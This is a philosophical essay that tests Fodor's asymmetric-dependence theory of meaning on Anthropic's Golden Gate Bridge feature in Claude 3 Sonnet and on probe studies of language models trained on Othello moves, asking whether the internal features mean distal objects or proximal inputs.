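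According to Fodor's theory of meaning, COW represents cows because it is reliably connected with them. But according to his computational theory of mind, that connection exists because the system contains representations and reasons with them. *Covariance II* concludes that "you can't have it both ways" without weakening one of the two explanations. Cummins would give up the theory of meaning, because he wants an account of representation that supports the computational theory.

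Fodor had an answer ready about vocabulary. He treats having a belief as being in a state with a certain causal role, so he can pick out the mechanisms that produce beliefs simply as the ones that put the organism into such states. That description doesn't say what any belief is about. Cummins thinks that avoiding the forbidden words in this way is far too easy, and he gives a recipe for it:

1. Find an actual occasion on which a cat caused CAT.
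2. Name whatever mechanism was at work on that occasion M.
3. Say that if M operated on a cat in circumstances like those, CAT would result.

The third statement contains no semantic terms, and it may well be true. But it explains nothing about representation, because nobody can say what M is, or what counts as similar circumstances, without describing the inferences involved. Cummins compares it to an account of caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought made things hot. If asked what caloric is, someone might say it is the stuff that increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove. That answer isn't circular, but it only points to an example.

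The comparison is a little harsh. A description that picks something out without explaining it can still be useful, as when people identified water as the stuff in the local lakes long before chemistry. Fodor also claimed only to show how something physical could have a meaning. But an account of how meaning is possible should not depend on other meanings, and the inferences that lead from a cow to COW depend on many, since a system has to represent horns to recognise a cow by them.

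Fodor could try to start from symbols that need no inference. Perhaps a symbol for a certain shade or edge responds directly to what falls on the retina. Once a few such symbols had meanings, the system could use them to infer that a cow was present, and COW could then get its meaning from the resulting connection between cows and COW. That would break the circle, and it suits Fodor's view that perception uses little general knowledge.

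But it relies heavily on the symbols that the theory explains worst. A symbol that responds directly to the senses is likely to have only one route or a few. Fodor relied on an open-ended variety of routes to keep COW from meaning a pattern, but that variety appears only when background beliefs are available, and beliefs already have content. This version of the circularity charge bears most directly on proximal content. It makes Fodor's argument that COW doesn't mean a pattern depend on meanings he hasn't yet explained, though it doesn't prove that COW does mean a pattern.

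### Putnam on causes and nearest worlds

Putnam's broader objection in *A Theory of Reference* is that the notions of cause and counterfactual Fodor borrows from the sciences already involve human interests. Being interested in something requires being able to think about it, so if Putnam is right, these notions include some of the aboutness Fodor set out to explain.

Putnam begins with examples of how we pick out causes. John eats badly, takes no exercise, has high blood pressure and suffers a heart attack. We say that his habits caused the attack if we want to know what would have happened had he followed his doctor's advice, and that his blood pressure caused it if we want to know what would have happened had his blood pressure been normal. Likewise, when a pressure cooker explodes, people blame the stuck valve. The absence of a hole elsewhere in the vessel also contributed, but nobody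 would ordinarily call it a cause.

Fodor can't avoid the problem by counting every contributory cause. Putnam points out that the past behaviour of English speakers contributes to every present use of the word "cat". It would still contribute if cats stopped causing people to use the word. But without that past behaviour, "cat" probably wouldn't be an English word, and cats wouldn't cause anyone to use it. The link between cats and the word therefore depends on the link between past behaviour and the word, which is the opposite of what Fodor's theory requires.

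Similarly, neurons can fire only because they maintain a voltage across their membranes at rest. Without that voltage, nothing could cause COW, whether a cow, a retinal pattern or an electrode. If every contributory cause counted, the resting voltage would be a better candidate for the dependence base than any of these. Strict robustness would still exclude it, because it contributes to every occurrence of COW. Fodor needs the ordinary notion of a cause, which treats the resting voltage as background.

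On that ordinary notion, the choice between cow and pattern may also vary with what people want to know, and different answers could all be right. A farmer who asks why the neighbour thought of a cow will mention the cow in the lane. An eye specialist comparing a healthy retina with a damaged one may mention the pattern, and a surgeon will mention the current.

A defender of Fodor can reply that our interests determine which question we ask, but not its answer. For example, whether COW would have occurred in this farmer had the lane been empty and everything else the same doesn't depend on anyone's interests. This reply seems right, and Putnam's claim that causation itself has a "cognitive dimension" is stronger than his case against Fodor requires. He needs only the claim that we can ask several questions, and that their answers pick out different links of the chain.

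Putnam makes a similar argument from counterfactuals. Someone says that a lump of sugar would have dissolved if they had put it in their coffee. The laws of physics allow extremely improbable situations in which it doesn't, but people ignore these as too far-fetched to be what the speaker had in mind. Putnam thinks that this is a judgement about what it is reasonable to consider, and that it doesn't follow from the laws of nature. It doesn't follow from Fodor's "other things being equal" laws either, because they allow exceptions and this lump might be one.

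The judgement matters in his example of soldiers and people who pretend to be soldiers. Both cause people to use the word "soldier". On Fodor's theory, the word means soldier only if real soldiers would still cause its use even if impostors didn't. Impostors might not cause its use because people could spot every one of them, but that would take extraordinary abilities. Putnam finds it more natural to suppose that the word would have a different meaning. In that case real soldiers wouldn't cause its use either, so the dependence would no longer be asymmetric.

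Fodor's general defence is that philosophers may use causes, counterfactuals and laws with exceptions because geology and evolutionary biology do. Putnam agrees that those sciences need them, but concludes that even describing rocks requires concepts that reflect human interests. Fodor could appeal to his view that laws are more basic than counterfactuals, but then he couldn't show that the laws make the symbol mean cows rather than sensory patterns.

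Putnam's argument suggests why Fodor's result can look right at first. With several routes, cows come out as the content of COW only if the links from cows to patterns stay fixed. Someone who imagines that COW has come to mean something else will naturally hold those links fixed, leaving the cows as they are and supposing that the old patterns no longer produce the symbol because its use has changed. Someone who imagines a new breed of cow will instead change the animals and let the patterns keep producing the symbol. Fodor needs the first supposition, but he can't justify it by saying that COW would have a different meaning.

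## A language-model feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers can test some of the suppositions in Fodor's condition on an artificial neural network, because they can read any internal connection, change it and run the network again. Nobody can rewire a farmer's brain in this way to find out what would happen if it stopped responding to the look of a cow. A well-known candidate for a symbol in such a network comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published two months later, describes a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco.

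### How the researchers found it

A language model takes in a series of text tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) explains that the model first turns each text token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then revise these lists, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier text tokens. In this way, the list for "Gate" can come to reflect that the word before it was "Golden".

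Templeton and colleagues examined these lists halfway through the model. A single number in a list rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, so they trained a second and much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each list into parts. It approximates a list x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder calculates each strength as w · x + c, with w and c learned for each direction, and replaces any negative result with zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million of these directions, or features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the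 model's activity at that layer.

One of the 34 million features, here called BRIDGE, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text that produced its strongest activations referred to the bridge. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (the feature is unrelated to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text), and the strong activations scored very well. BRIDGE was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in each of Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after the researchers had removed any English in brackets. Pictures of the bridge activated it too, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

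Activity in the BRIDGE direction affects what the model writes. This needed testing because the autoencoder is not part of the language model, so BRIDGE might have been only a convenient summary of the model's activity. The researchers held BRIDGE at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, the model usually replied that it had none. With BRIDGE amplified, Anthropic reports, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

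BRIDGE also activates weakly in response to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the research, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. If every weak activation counts as an occurrence of the symbol, BRIDGE has a severe disjunction problem. The simplest solution is to count only strong activations. This favors Fodor's theory, and it leaves open which link in the causal chain BRIDGE means.

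### The chain with fixed weights

When someone asks the finished model about the bridge, the chain is:

bridge → writer → text → text tokens → earlier layers → BRIDGE

Training is over, and nothing people type changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. An engineer could still edit them to see what would happen.

Suppose San Francisco gave the name "Golden Gate Bridge" to a new footbridge, and people stopped writing about the old bridge. The old bridge would no longer cause BRIDGE to activate, but the words "Golden Gate Bridge" still would, even in a message about the footbridge. Now suppose an engineer edited the weights so that no text activated BRIDGE. The old bridge would lose its connection to the feature too, because it affects the model only through what people write. (Photographs would be another route, but they are also inputs to the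 model, so the same argument applies.) The bridge's connection to BRIDGE depends asymmetrically on the text's connection to it, so the text is the better candidate for the meaning of BRIDGE.

The text then loses to the text tokens for the same reason, and they lose to the activity of the earlier layers.

| Link that breaks | How it might break | What would still activate BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| bridge → writer | People lose all interest in the bridge | The same words from any other source |
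| writer → text | Writers adopt a new vocabulary | The old words |
| text → text tokens | New software divides words differently | The old series of text tokens |
| text tokens → earlier layers | An engineer scrambles the first lists of numbers | The old activity in the earlier layers |
| earlier layers → BRIDGE | An engineer edits the last weights before the feature | Only direct interference with the feature |

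As in the brain, the content shifts from distal to proximal causes, but a language model computes in separate layers, so there is definitely a last stage before the feature. On the three-condition version of Fodor's theory, BRIDGE means the activity of the layer just before the feature.

The text's advantage over the bridge is also easier to establish here than the retinal pattern's advantage over the cow. With fixed weights, the strength of BRIDGE is a mathematical function of the input. The same text produces the same activation, apart from rounding errors, whether a San Francisco resident wrote it or a program strung the letters together at random. We can know this without judging which possible world is nearest. In Roche and Sober's terms, the input completely screens off the bridge from the activation.

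The amplification experiment is analogous to placing an electrode next to the neurons of COW. While the researchers hold BRIDGE at a high value, it is active whatever the earlier layers do. The interference does not depend on any earlier cause of BRIDGE, so every earlier cause fails Fodor's second condition. Without the interference, the preceding layer causes every occurrence of BRIDGE, so Fodor's strict reading of robustness rules out that layer as its meaning. BRIDGE therefore has no meaning in either situation under his full list of conditions.

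Researchers have a good way of choosing between some candidates for what a feature represents. Templeton and colleagues found another feature that responded to a misspelled variable name in a computer program. To check whether it represented spelling mistakes, they tried a misspelling in ordinary English, and the feature did not respond. It did respond to programs that divided by zero or passed invalid values to a function, so they concluded that it represents errors in code. This method can distinguish two properties of a text, but it can't show whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents text or the bridge itself, because every test varies the input and leaves the world outside the model as it was.

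### A very long list that is not open

The bridge can activate BRIDGE through a huge variety of inputs, including its name, a Greek encyclopedia, a description that never names it and a photograph. But a language model's possible inputs are finite, so they don't form an open disjunction. Fodor's claim that no simple symbol can mean an open disjunction therefore seems no more helpful here than it was with cows.

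Take a model with 100,000 possible text tokens and room for 1,000 of them. Each position can hold any of the 100,000, so the number of full-length inputs is:

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

Shorter texts add only about 0.001% to this number. The total is finite, although it far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80) and includes many gibberish inputs. For each input, the weights determine whether BRIDGE reaches a given strength. The same is true of a model with room for 200,000 text tokens, which would have about 10^1,000,000 possible inputs. Adding pictures makes no difference in principle, since a digital picture has a limited number of pixels, each with a limited number of possible colours.

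Fodor's list of routes to COW was open because a thinker could always acquire another belief that made another pattern suggest a cow. Similarly, a prompt to a language model might begin by explaining that "the old lady" will be a code name for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which those three words might activate BRIDGE. But the explanation is part of the input, so the whole prompt was already one of the 10^5,000 possible inputs.

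Fodor can give up the claim that the list is open and still object to the list. On his view, a law relates properties, and a list of strings in a dozen languages isn't a property that any science would recognise, even if someone could in principle finish writing it down. The length of the list hardly matters to this objection, since three unrelated strings would make as poor a kind as 10^4,000 of them.

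However, a similar objection probably applies to the Golden Gate Bridge, because it is a single object. A science that has no laws about a list of strings probably has none about one particular bridge either. Fodor would have to appeal to the property of being that bridge, and then explain why that property can appear in a law when the property of being on the list cannot.

The strings do share the property of mentioning the bridge, and Anthropic describes the feature as sensitive to mentions of it. "Mentions the Golden Gate Bridge" contains no disjunction, but it is a property of texts, so BRIDGE would mean a mention of the bridge and not the bridge, which isn't what Fodor wants. The model also doesn't respond to a text because the text mentions something. The program that strings letters together at random mentions nothing, but if it happened to produce the right words, they would still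 activate BRIDGE.

Variety among the inputs also does not count against the candidates inside the model. Texts in seven languages and a photograph all produce activity in one direction, and a single inequality, w · x + c > 0, describes when the feature is active. The activity one layer earlier may well have a similarly compact description. If the list of texts is too varied to figure in a law, the next candidate is this inner activity, so excluding the texts does not strengthen the case for the bridge.

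If we held the links from the bridge to the text fixed, each wording's connection with BRIDGE would depend on the bridge's own connection with it, as happened with cows under the same restriction. But the restriction is odd for a finished model, because after training the model's responses stay the same while people keep changing what they write.

### What the bridge did during training

The bridge has a better claim to be the feature's content if we consider how the model was trained. The words "Golden Gate Bridge" activate this feature because people saw the bridge and wrote about it, and Anthropic trained a model on what people had written. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes the general chain, in which things in the world shape what people do, what people do shapes their language, that language supplies the training data, and training shapes the numbers inside the model.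 If nobody had written about the bridge, BRIDGE would presumably not have formed.

Templeton and colleagues have some evidence for this. Chemical elements that were common in the training text nearly always had their own feature, while rare or absent elements did not. They found the same tendency for cities, animals and foods. They estimate that finding a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion working features.

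But the language model and the autoencoder learned from very similar texts, so the researchers could not tell how much a word's frequency affects what the model learns and how much it affects only what the autoencoder finds. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Retraining the language model without the relevant text would be a more direct test.

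If BRIDGE would not have formed without the bridge, then the effect of the words depends on the bridge, which is the direction Fodor needs. But the dependence is diachronic. If the bridge vanished tonight, the model's weights would not change, and the words would still activate BRIDGE. Fodor's synchronic clause excludes this kind of dependence, and without the clause his theory would imply that a conditioned dog's salivation at a bell means food. The model is a purer case of diachronic dependence than the dog, because a dog that repeatedly hears the bell without being fed eventually stops salivating, whereas a model with fixed weights never unlearns anything.

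Fodor would not quite get an asymmetry from the feature's history either. Before training, neither the bridge nor any text activated BRIDGE. The two connections formed together, and neither would have formed without writing about the bridge. The bridge's connection does not depend on any single wording, since the model could have missed one Greek sentence and still acquired the feature. But it does depend on the text as a whole, because the bridge would have had no effect on BRIDGE if text had none, so the dependence runs both ways.

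### A bridge that never existed

In Norse myth, a burning rainbow bridge called Bifröst joins the world of humans to the world of the gods. People have written a good deal about it. If frequency in the text is what matters, a model trained on enough of this writing should form a feature for Bifröst, and a large enough autoencoder should find it. The feature would form in the same way as BRIDGE, except that the chain would begin with storytellers:

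storytellers → text → text tokens → earlier layers → BIFRÖST

Training, then, requires text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge itself mattered because it gave people something to write about, and a famous plan for a bridge that nobody built might have done nearly as well.

On the 1990 version of Fodor's theory, BIFRÖST can't mean Bifröst, because Bifröst has never caused anything. Fodor could say, as he could about unicorns, that the symbol is really a compound of RAINBOW and a general symbol for bridges. Such compounds seem possible in a language model. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model without a feature for New York City could still pick it out by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with a feature for places in New York State. But when a model forms a single direction for a name because the name is common, that feature is unlikely to be a compound.

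The Golden Gate Bridge and Bifröst features show that a history of training on text can't by itself supply a distal object. To find one, we have to look further back, to what the writers were writing about. It doesn't follow that both features mean text, although text is what they share and that reading would treat them alike. People also think about Bifröst after reading about it, and nobody infers from this that their thoughts about the Golden Gate Bridge are about sentences.

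### Reference through other people's words

That is what most philosophers who defend reference in language models do. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but Gödel proved this. Luke repeats the sentence in a text message. He knows nothing else about Peano, and his one belief fits Gödel better, but he has said something false about Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would have said nothing. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

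A language model may have learned the name from the same sentence that Luke read. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model needs no experience of Peano for its word to refer to him, as long as it belongs to the community in the relevant sense, but they don't claim to have shown that it does. Saul Kripke, a founder of this approach, held that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that externalism about reference does not remove the need for such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some implicit intention of this kind may be necessary, and leave open whether a model can have one.

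Their account is about the words a model writes, while Fodor's is about symbols inside a mind, but one of their examples connects the two. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is through a text screen, which he learns to use competently. If he read about the Golden Gate Bridge, the causal chain would be almost the same as the model's, and by Fodor's condition his thoughts would be about text or something even closer to him. Most people would say that Izzy can think about the bridge. If they are right, the proximal verdict on BRIDGE may reveal more about Fodor's condition than about language models.

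Others reach the same conclusion about words by different means. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) also defends reference on externalist grounds. But Mandelkern and Linzen report that Cappelen and Dever think the standard accounts suffer from "crippling anthropocentric biases" and don't apply to language models as they stand. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, deny that models belong to our speech communities. On Mandelkern and Linzen's summary, they hold that the words refer anyway, because models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible. This claim concerns causal dependence, but it doesn't address which of two causes depends on the other.

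Rhee accepts that a model can inherit reference through a chain of use, but thinks this leaves out how the inherited connection works inside the model. He also rejects the picture of reference as a single link from an expression to an object. He thinks a model treats "Golden Gate Bridge" as a name for the bridge through a profile of relations to the city, its history and what people do there. The features nearest to BRIDGE fit this description quite well. They include features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. Fodor could not use these relations, because he wanted a symbol to have its meaning even if it were the only one in the system.

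### Selection and the bridge

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) contains the proposal closest to Fodor's in its aims. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to explain the content of a model's internal states without assuming that those states already have any. According to the summary they wrote after publishing the final version in 2026, to have content a state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain, and a process such as evolution or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

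Both the bridge and the text meet the first condition, since BRIDGE carries information about both, and more reliably about the text. The choice between them therefore depends on selection. Their main argument here concerns the further training that companies give a chatbot to make its answers accurate. Whether it is accurate to say that the Golden Gate Bridge has two towers depends on the bridge. If BRIDGE survived this training because it helped the model give true answers, then the bridge is part of the explanation of why the model has the feature.

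This argument for distal content is better than any based on breaking links, but it is not conclusive, because the people who judge the answers have mostly read about the bridge too. If every reference book gave the wrong opening date, training would probably reward that date. Selection might then favour a state that tracks what people write about the bridge, much as the toad's mechanism has the function of responding to worm-shaped patterns as well as to worms. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises the related worry that models might rely on internal structures that capture only statistical relationships among text tokens. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world matters, but argues that they have not solved the problem.

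Adding a camera alone would not help. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that receives pictures still needs the right history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Fodor's condition gives a similar result, because a picture would still activate BRIDGE even if the bridge no longer produced such pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière find recent robot models more interesting. These learn from images, language and movements together, and training keeps some of their internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result in the world.

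### Who uses causal dependence?

Papers in this literature often cite Fodor, but usually for work other than his asymmetric dependence theory. Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions on representation and call two of them Fodorian: a representation must affect behaviour, and reasoning with it must follow familiar patterns. The amplification experiment showed that BRIDGE meets the first. Neither condition concerns whether one cause depends on another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation has to deal with Fodor's disjunction problem, and that a causal theory must also consider what a representation does within a larger system. It adds that theories based only on evolutionary history will be hard to apply to language models, which did not evolve.

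In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned a later list of Fodor's requirements for concepts, from 1998, into tests for networks that classify images. One requirement is that concepts apply to things in the world. A network passes the test for this requirement if it labels each image as an ideal human would. The images were computer-generated arrangements of shapes, with no objects beyond them for the labels to apply to, so the question of whether a label's content was proximal or distal could not arise.

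Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks constantly use causal dependence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects their methods with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation, on which one event causes another if a chain of counterfactual dependence links them. Many of these methods are meant to find the chain by which an input leads to a model's behaviour. Since the methods start from the input, researchers who use them test the links from the text to BRIDGE and assume the link from the bridge to the text.

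## A network trained on Othello moves

Nobody can rerun history to find out what a language model would have learned if people had written differently about the Golden Gate Bridge. Board games are easier to experiment on, because a program can generate the games and researchers can change the rules. The best-studied case is Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs on the board, so it has at most 60 moves.

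Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves. A move such as D3 names a square, but the network received it as one of 60 arbitrary words. One version of the network learned from about 140,000 championship games between people. Another learned from 20 million synthetic games, made by a program choosing legal moves at random. In games outside its training data, the synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

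The network had not simply memorised games. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues retrained the network on games that began with only three of them. Its error rate rose only to 0.02%.

### Finding the board

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. Each probe classified one square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time for the synthetic version and 9.4% for the championship version. The error rate was about 25% for an untrained network, so the probes weren't just computing the board themselves.

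These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which can only detect a direction in the activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the errors came from the labels. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time. So each square has a direction for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty", and these are features in the same sense as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

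The features also affect what the network predicts. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one disc changed colour, then checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average to 0.10 simply by adding the right direction to the activity.

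Later work supports these findings. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that built each of these directions from one part for the square and one for its colour. The probe still read the board with 99% accuracy, and the parts for the squares formed a pattern that reflected the board's rows and columns. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their internal features matched closely after a linear transformation. This is good evidence that the models learned something similar, but they all learned it from the same lists of moves.

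### The board or the moves?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the results as evidence that the network represents the external state of the board. But the moves determine the board, so any feature that carries information about the board also carries information about the moves.

The features for empty squares illustrate the difficulty. A square outside the centre is empty in Othello exactly when nobody has played there, since discs change colour but never leave the board. So "A4 is empty" is true whenever "the word A4 has not occurred in the list" is true. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's direction for "empty" was nearly the opposite of its direction for "this move has occurred", with a similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite.

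The relation isn't one-to-one, though, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. For a simpler example, suppose a machine has a counter that starts at 0. The machine prints u whenever the counter goes up by one and d whenever it goes down by one. The counter must stay between −3 and 3, so the next letter partly depends on the counter's current value, and tracking that value helps a network predict the letter. The strings uud, udu and duu all leave the counter at 1. Suppose that a trained network has a feature, ONE, that is active after all three.

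ONE could mean that the counter is at 1, that the string is one of these three, or that the string contains one more u than d. The last candidate also covers longer strings, including ten strings of five letters. Fodor's ban on open disjunctions doesn't exclude it, because it isn't a disjunction. A network could easily respond to this property by adding 1 for each u and subtracting 1 for each d.

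Othello has no such simple tally, because the order of the moves can affect which discs change colour. The lists that leave a given square "mine" have nothing in common that is easy to state, except that playing them out by the rules has this result. The board therefore provides the most convenient description of what the feature responds to. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adopts a description of this kind, and takes the network to be about the process by which each move updates the board. However, Fodor's theory requires a cause, which a convenient description may not name.

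### Different routes to the same board

Experiments can rule out some of these candidates. If ONE meant only "uud, udu or duu", it would be inactive after uuudd, even though the counter would again be at 1. The corresponding test for Othello is to give the network two lists of moves that lead to the same board.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with Li and colleagues' two networks. For each pair of move lists, they sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first list and checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second list. The pair failed if any move did not meet this threshold. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 out of 1 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although probes could decode most of the board from both.

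This comparison is a little unfair to the championship version, which had to predict what people would play, because two openings that reach the same board may suggest different kinds of player. A second test avoids this problem because it only requires legal moves. Vafa and colleagues gave each of the network's moves a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal one, then let the network continue. The synthetic version still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship version completed only 5%. So even when a board can be read from a network's activity, the network may not use it consistently.

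Even the synthetic games may not make a network sort lists by board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Othello, then assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained each network briefly on 100 labelled lists and looked at how it labelled others. A network that sorts lists by board should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board. The transformer, the kind of network used in language models, scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored about the same.

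The network also had trouble telling different boards apart, especially boards that allowed the same next moves. It scored 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on pairs that allowed different moves. This suggests the set of legal next moves as another candidate for what the network represents. Nanda and colleagues had already found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. But changing the board features still changed its predictions at that stage, so the network was still using them.

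Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested networks on something close to the counter. A point moves left or right along a line of five positions, or stays where it is, and the network receives only the list of steps. The transformer's top prediction was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 on a test of whether it treated different routes to the same position alike. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a list one step at a time, scored 0.78.

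These tests measure how a network learns a new task, not what information its activity already carries. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers that keep more information than they need to predict the next step. They were trained on walks on a grid, with different destinations and obstacles for different networks. At an early stage, all of them represented the walker's position divided by the number of steps taken, and they did so in nearly the same way, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.97. But that quantity is also the average of the steps in the string, so this result, too, fits both the position and a property of the string.

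### When the counter and the string disagree

The string normally determines the counter, so applying Fodor's condition requires a case in which the two don't match. A fault might move the counter without printing anything, or make the printer produce the wrong letters, while the network's weights stay fixed.

| What happens | Counter | String | Is ONE active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | udu | yes |
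| A fault sets the counter to 1 | 1 | ddd | no |
| The printer produces the wrong letters | −3 | udu | yes |

ONE follows the string in every case, and the counter affects it only through the string. Fodor's condition therefore favours the nearer cause, "one more u than d", over "the counter is at 1", as it did with the bridge and the text.

The fault can affect the network only once it affects the letters. After ddd the network predicts u, because a counter at −3 can't go any lower. If the counter is really at 1, the machine may print another d, and dddd is a string that no working machine could produce. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied the equivalent in Othello, a list of moves that includes an illegal one. Linear probes on the network's activity could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones. A simpler method, which compared how much the activity changed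 from move to move before and after a given move, scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Othello is an even harder case for Fodor than the counter. In the machine, the counter moved and the printer responded, so the counter was at least a cause of the string. When a program generates an Othello game, it chooses a move, which changes the board and adds a word to the list:

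move → board

move → list of moves → feature

The current board is an effect of the moves already played, so it can't have caused the list of those moves. It therefore doesn't meet Fodor's first condition, although it influences later moves by limiting which are legal. The legal next moves don't meet the condition either, because nobody has played them yet.

The best evidence that the network represents the board comes from altering its activity. Besides the 1,000 ordinary positions, Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach. When they altered the network's activity to match each of these boards, its predictions contained 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 without the alteration. Because no legal list of moves leads to these boards, the altered activity could not merely have been recording which legal list had occurred.

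Someone who thinks the features represent the list of moves could reply that each square's feature stands for a separate property of the list, and that the researchers created a combination of properties that no legal list has. That may be right, but the network then responded to this combination just as the rules of Othello require for discs on squares. A theory of content that included a symbol's effects could count this as evidence that the features represent the board. Fodor's condition covers only a symbol's causes, so the researchers' alteration would have the same status as the electrode.

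### Changing the rules and training again

Suppose the machine's rules change so that d resets the counter to 0, while u still raises it by one, up to a limit of 3. The string uud then leaves the counter at 0, udu leaves it at 1, and duu leaves it at 2. A new network trained on strings from the altered machine might develop a feature that is active after udu but not after the other two.

That would be good evidence that the old feature owed its pattern of responses to the old rules, and it would count against the idea that networks tally letters regardless of what the machine does. But the dependence is diachronic, because the rules affect the feature through training. If a fault set the new machine's counter to 1 while the string read ddd, the new feature would still follow the string. It would respond to a different property, namely that exactly one u has occurred since the last d or the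 start of the string.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) ran this kind of experiment with Othello in *MetaOthello*. In one of their variants, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs leave the board, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves also differ. They trained new networks on 20 million games of each variant, and linear probes could read the appropriate board from each network. The variant that removes discs is particularly useful because a square can become empty after someone has played there, so "empty" and "never played" are no longer equivalent. The probes could still identify empty squares.

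Chawla and colleagues also trained one network on both ordinary games and games that scrambled which word stood for which square. The board directions for the two kinds of game were almost unrelated at first, with a similarity of about 0.03. A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The network had therefore learned a structure that didn't depend on particular words. This is strong evidence against the view that the content is a bare list of strings, but weaker evidence against the view that it is a property both sets of strings share.

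Networks trained on two sets of rules provide a real case of one string with two boards, because some lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different positions. The network's activity depends only on the list, so it is the same whichever game produced the list. When such lists were common in training, the network kept information about both boards.

When move lists legal in both games were rare, the network represented mainly one game's board. A random game of the variant that removes discs almost never remains legal in ordinary Othello for more than 12 moves. Chawla and colleagues expect at most about one game in 20 million to do so. When the network was given lists legal in both games, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only about 67%.

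Suppose a game of the variant produced one of these lists by luck. If the features represent the board of the game that someone is actually playing, the network has made a mistake, like the person who took a horse for a cow at dusk. If they represent a property of the list, it has made no mistake. The experiment doesn't show which description is correct, because the network would do the same thing whichever is true.

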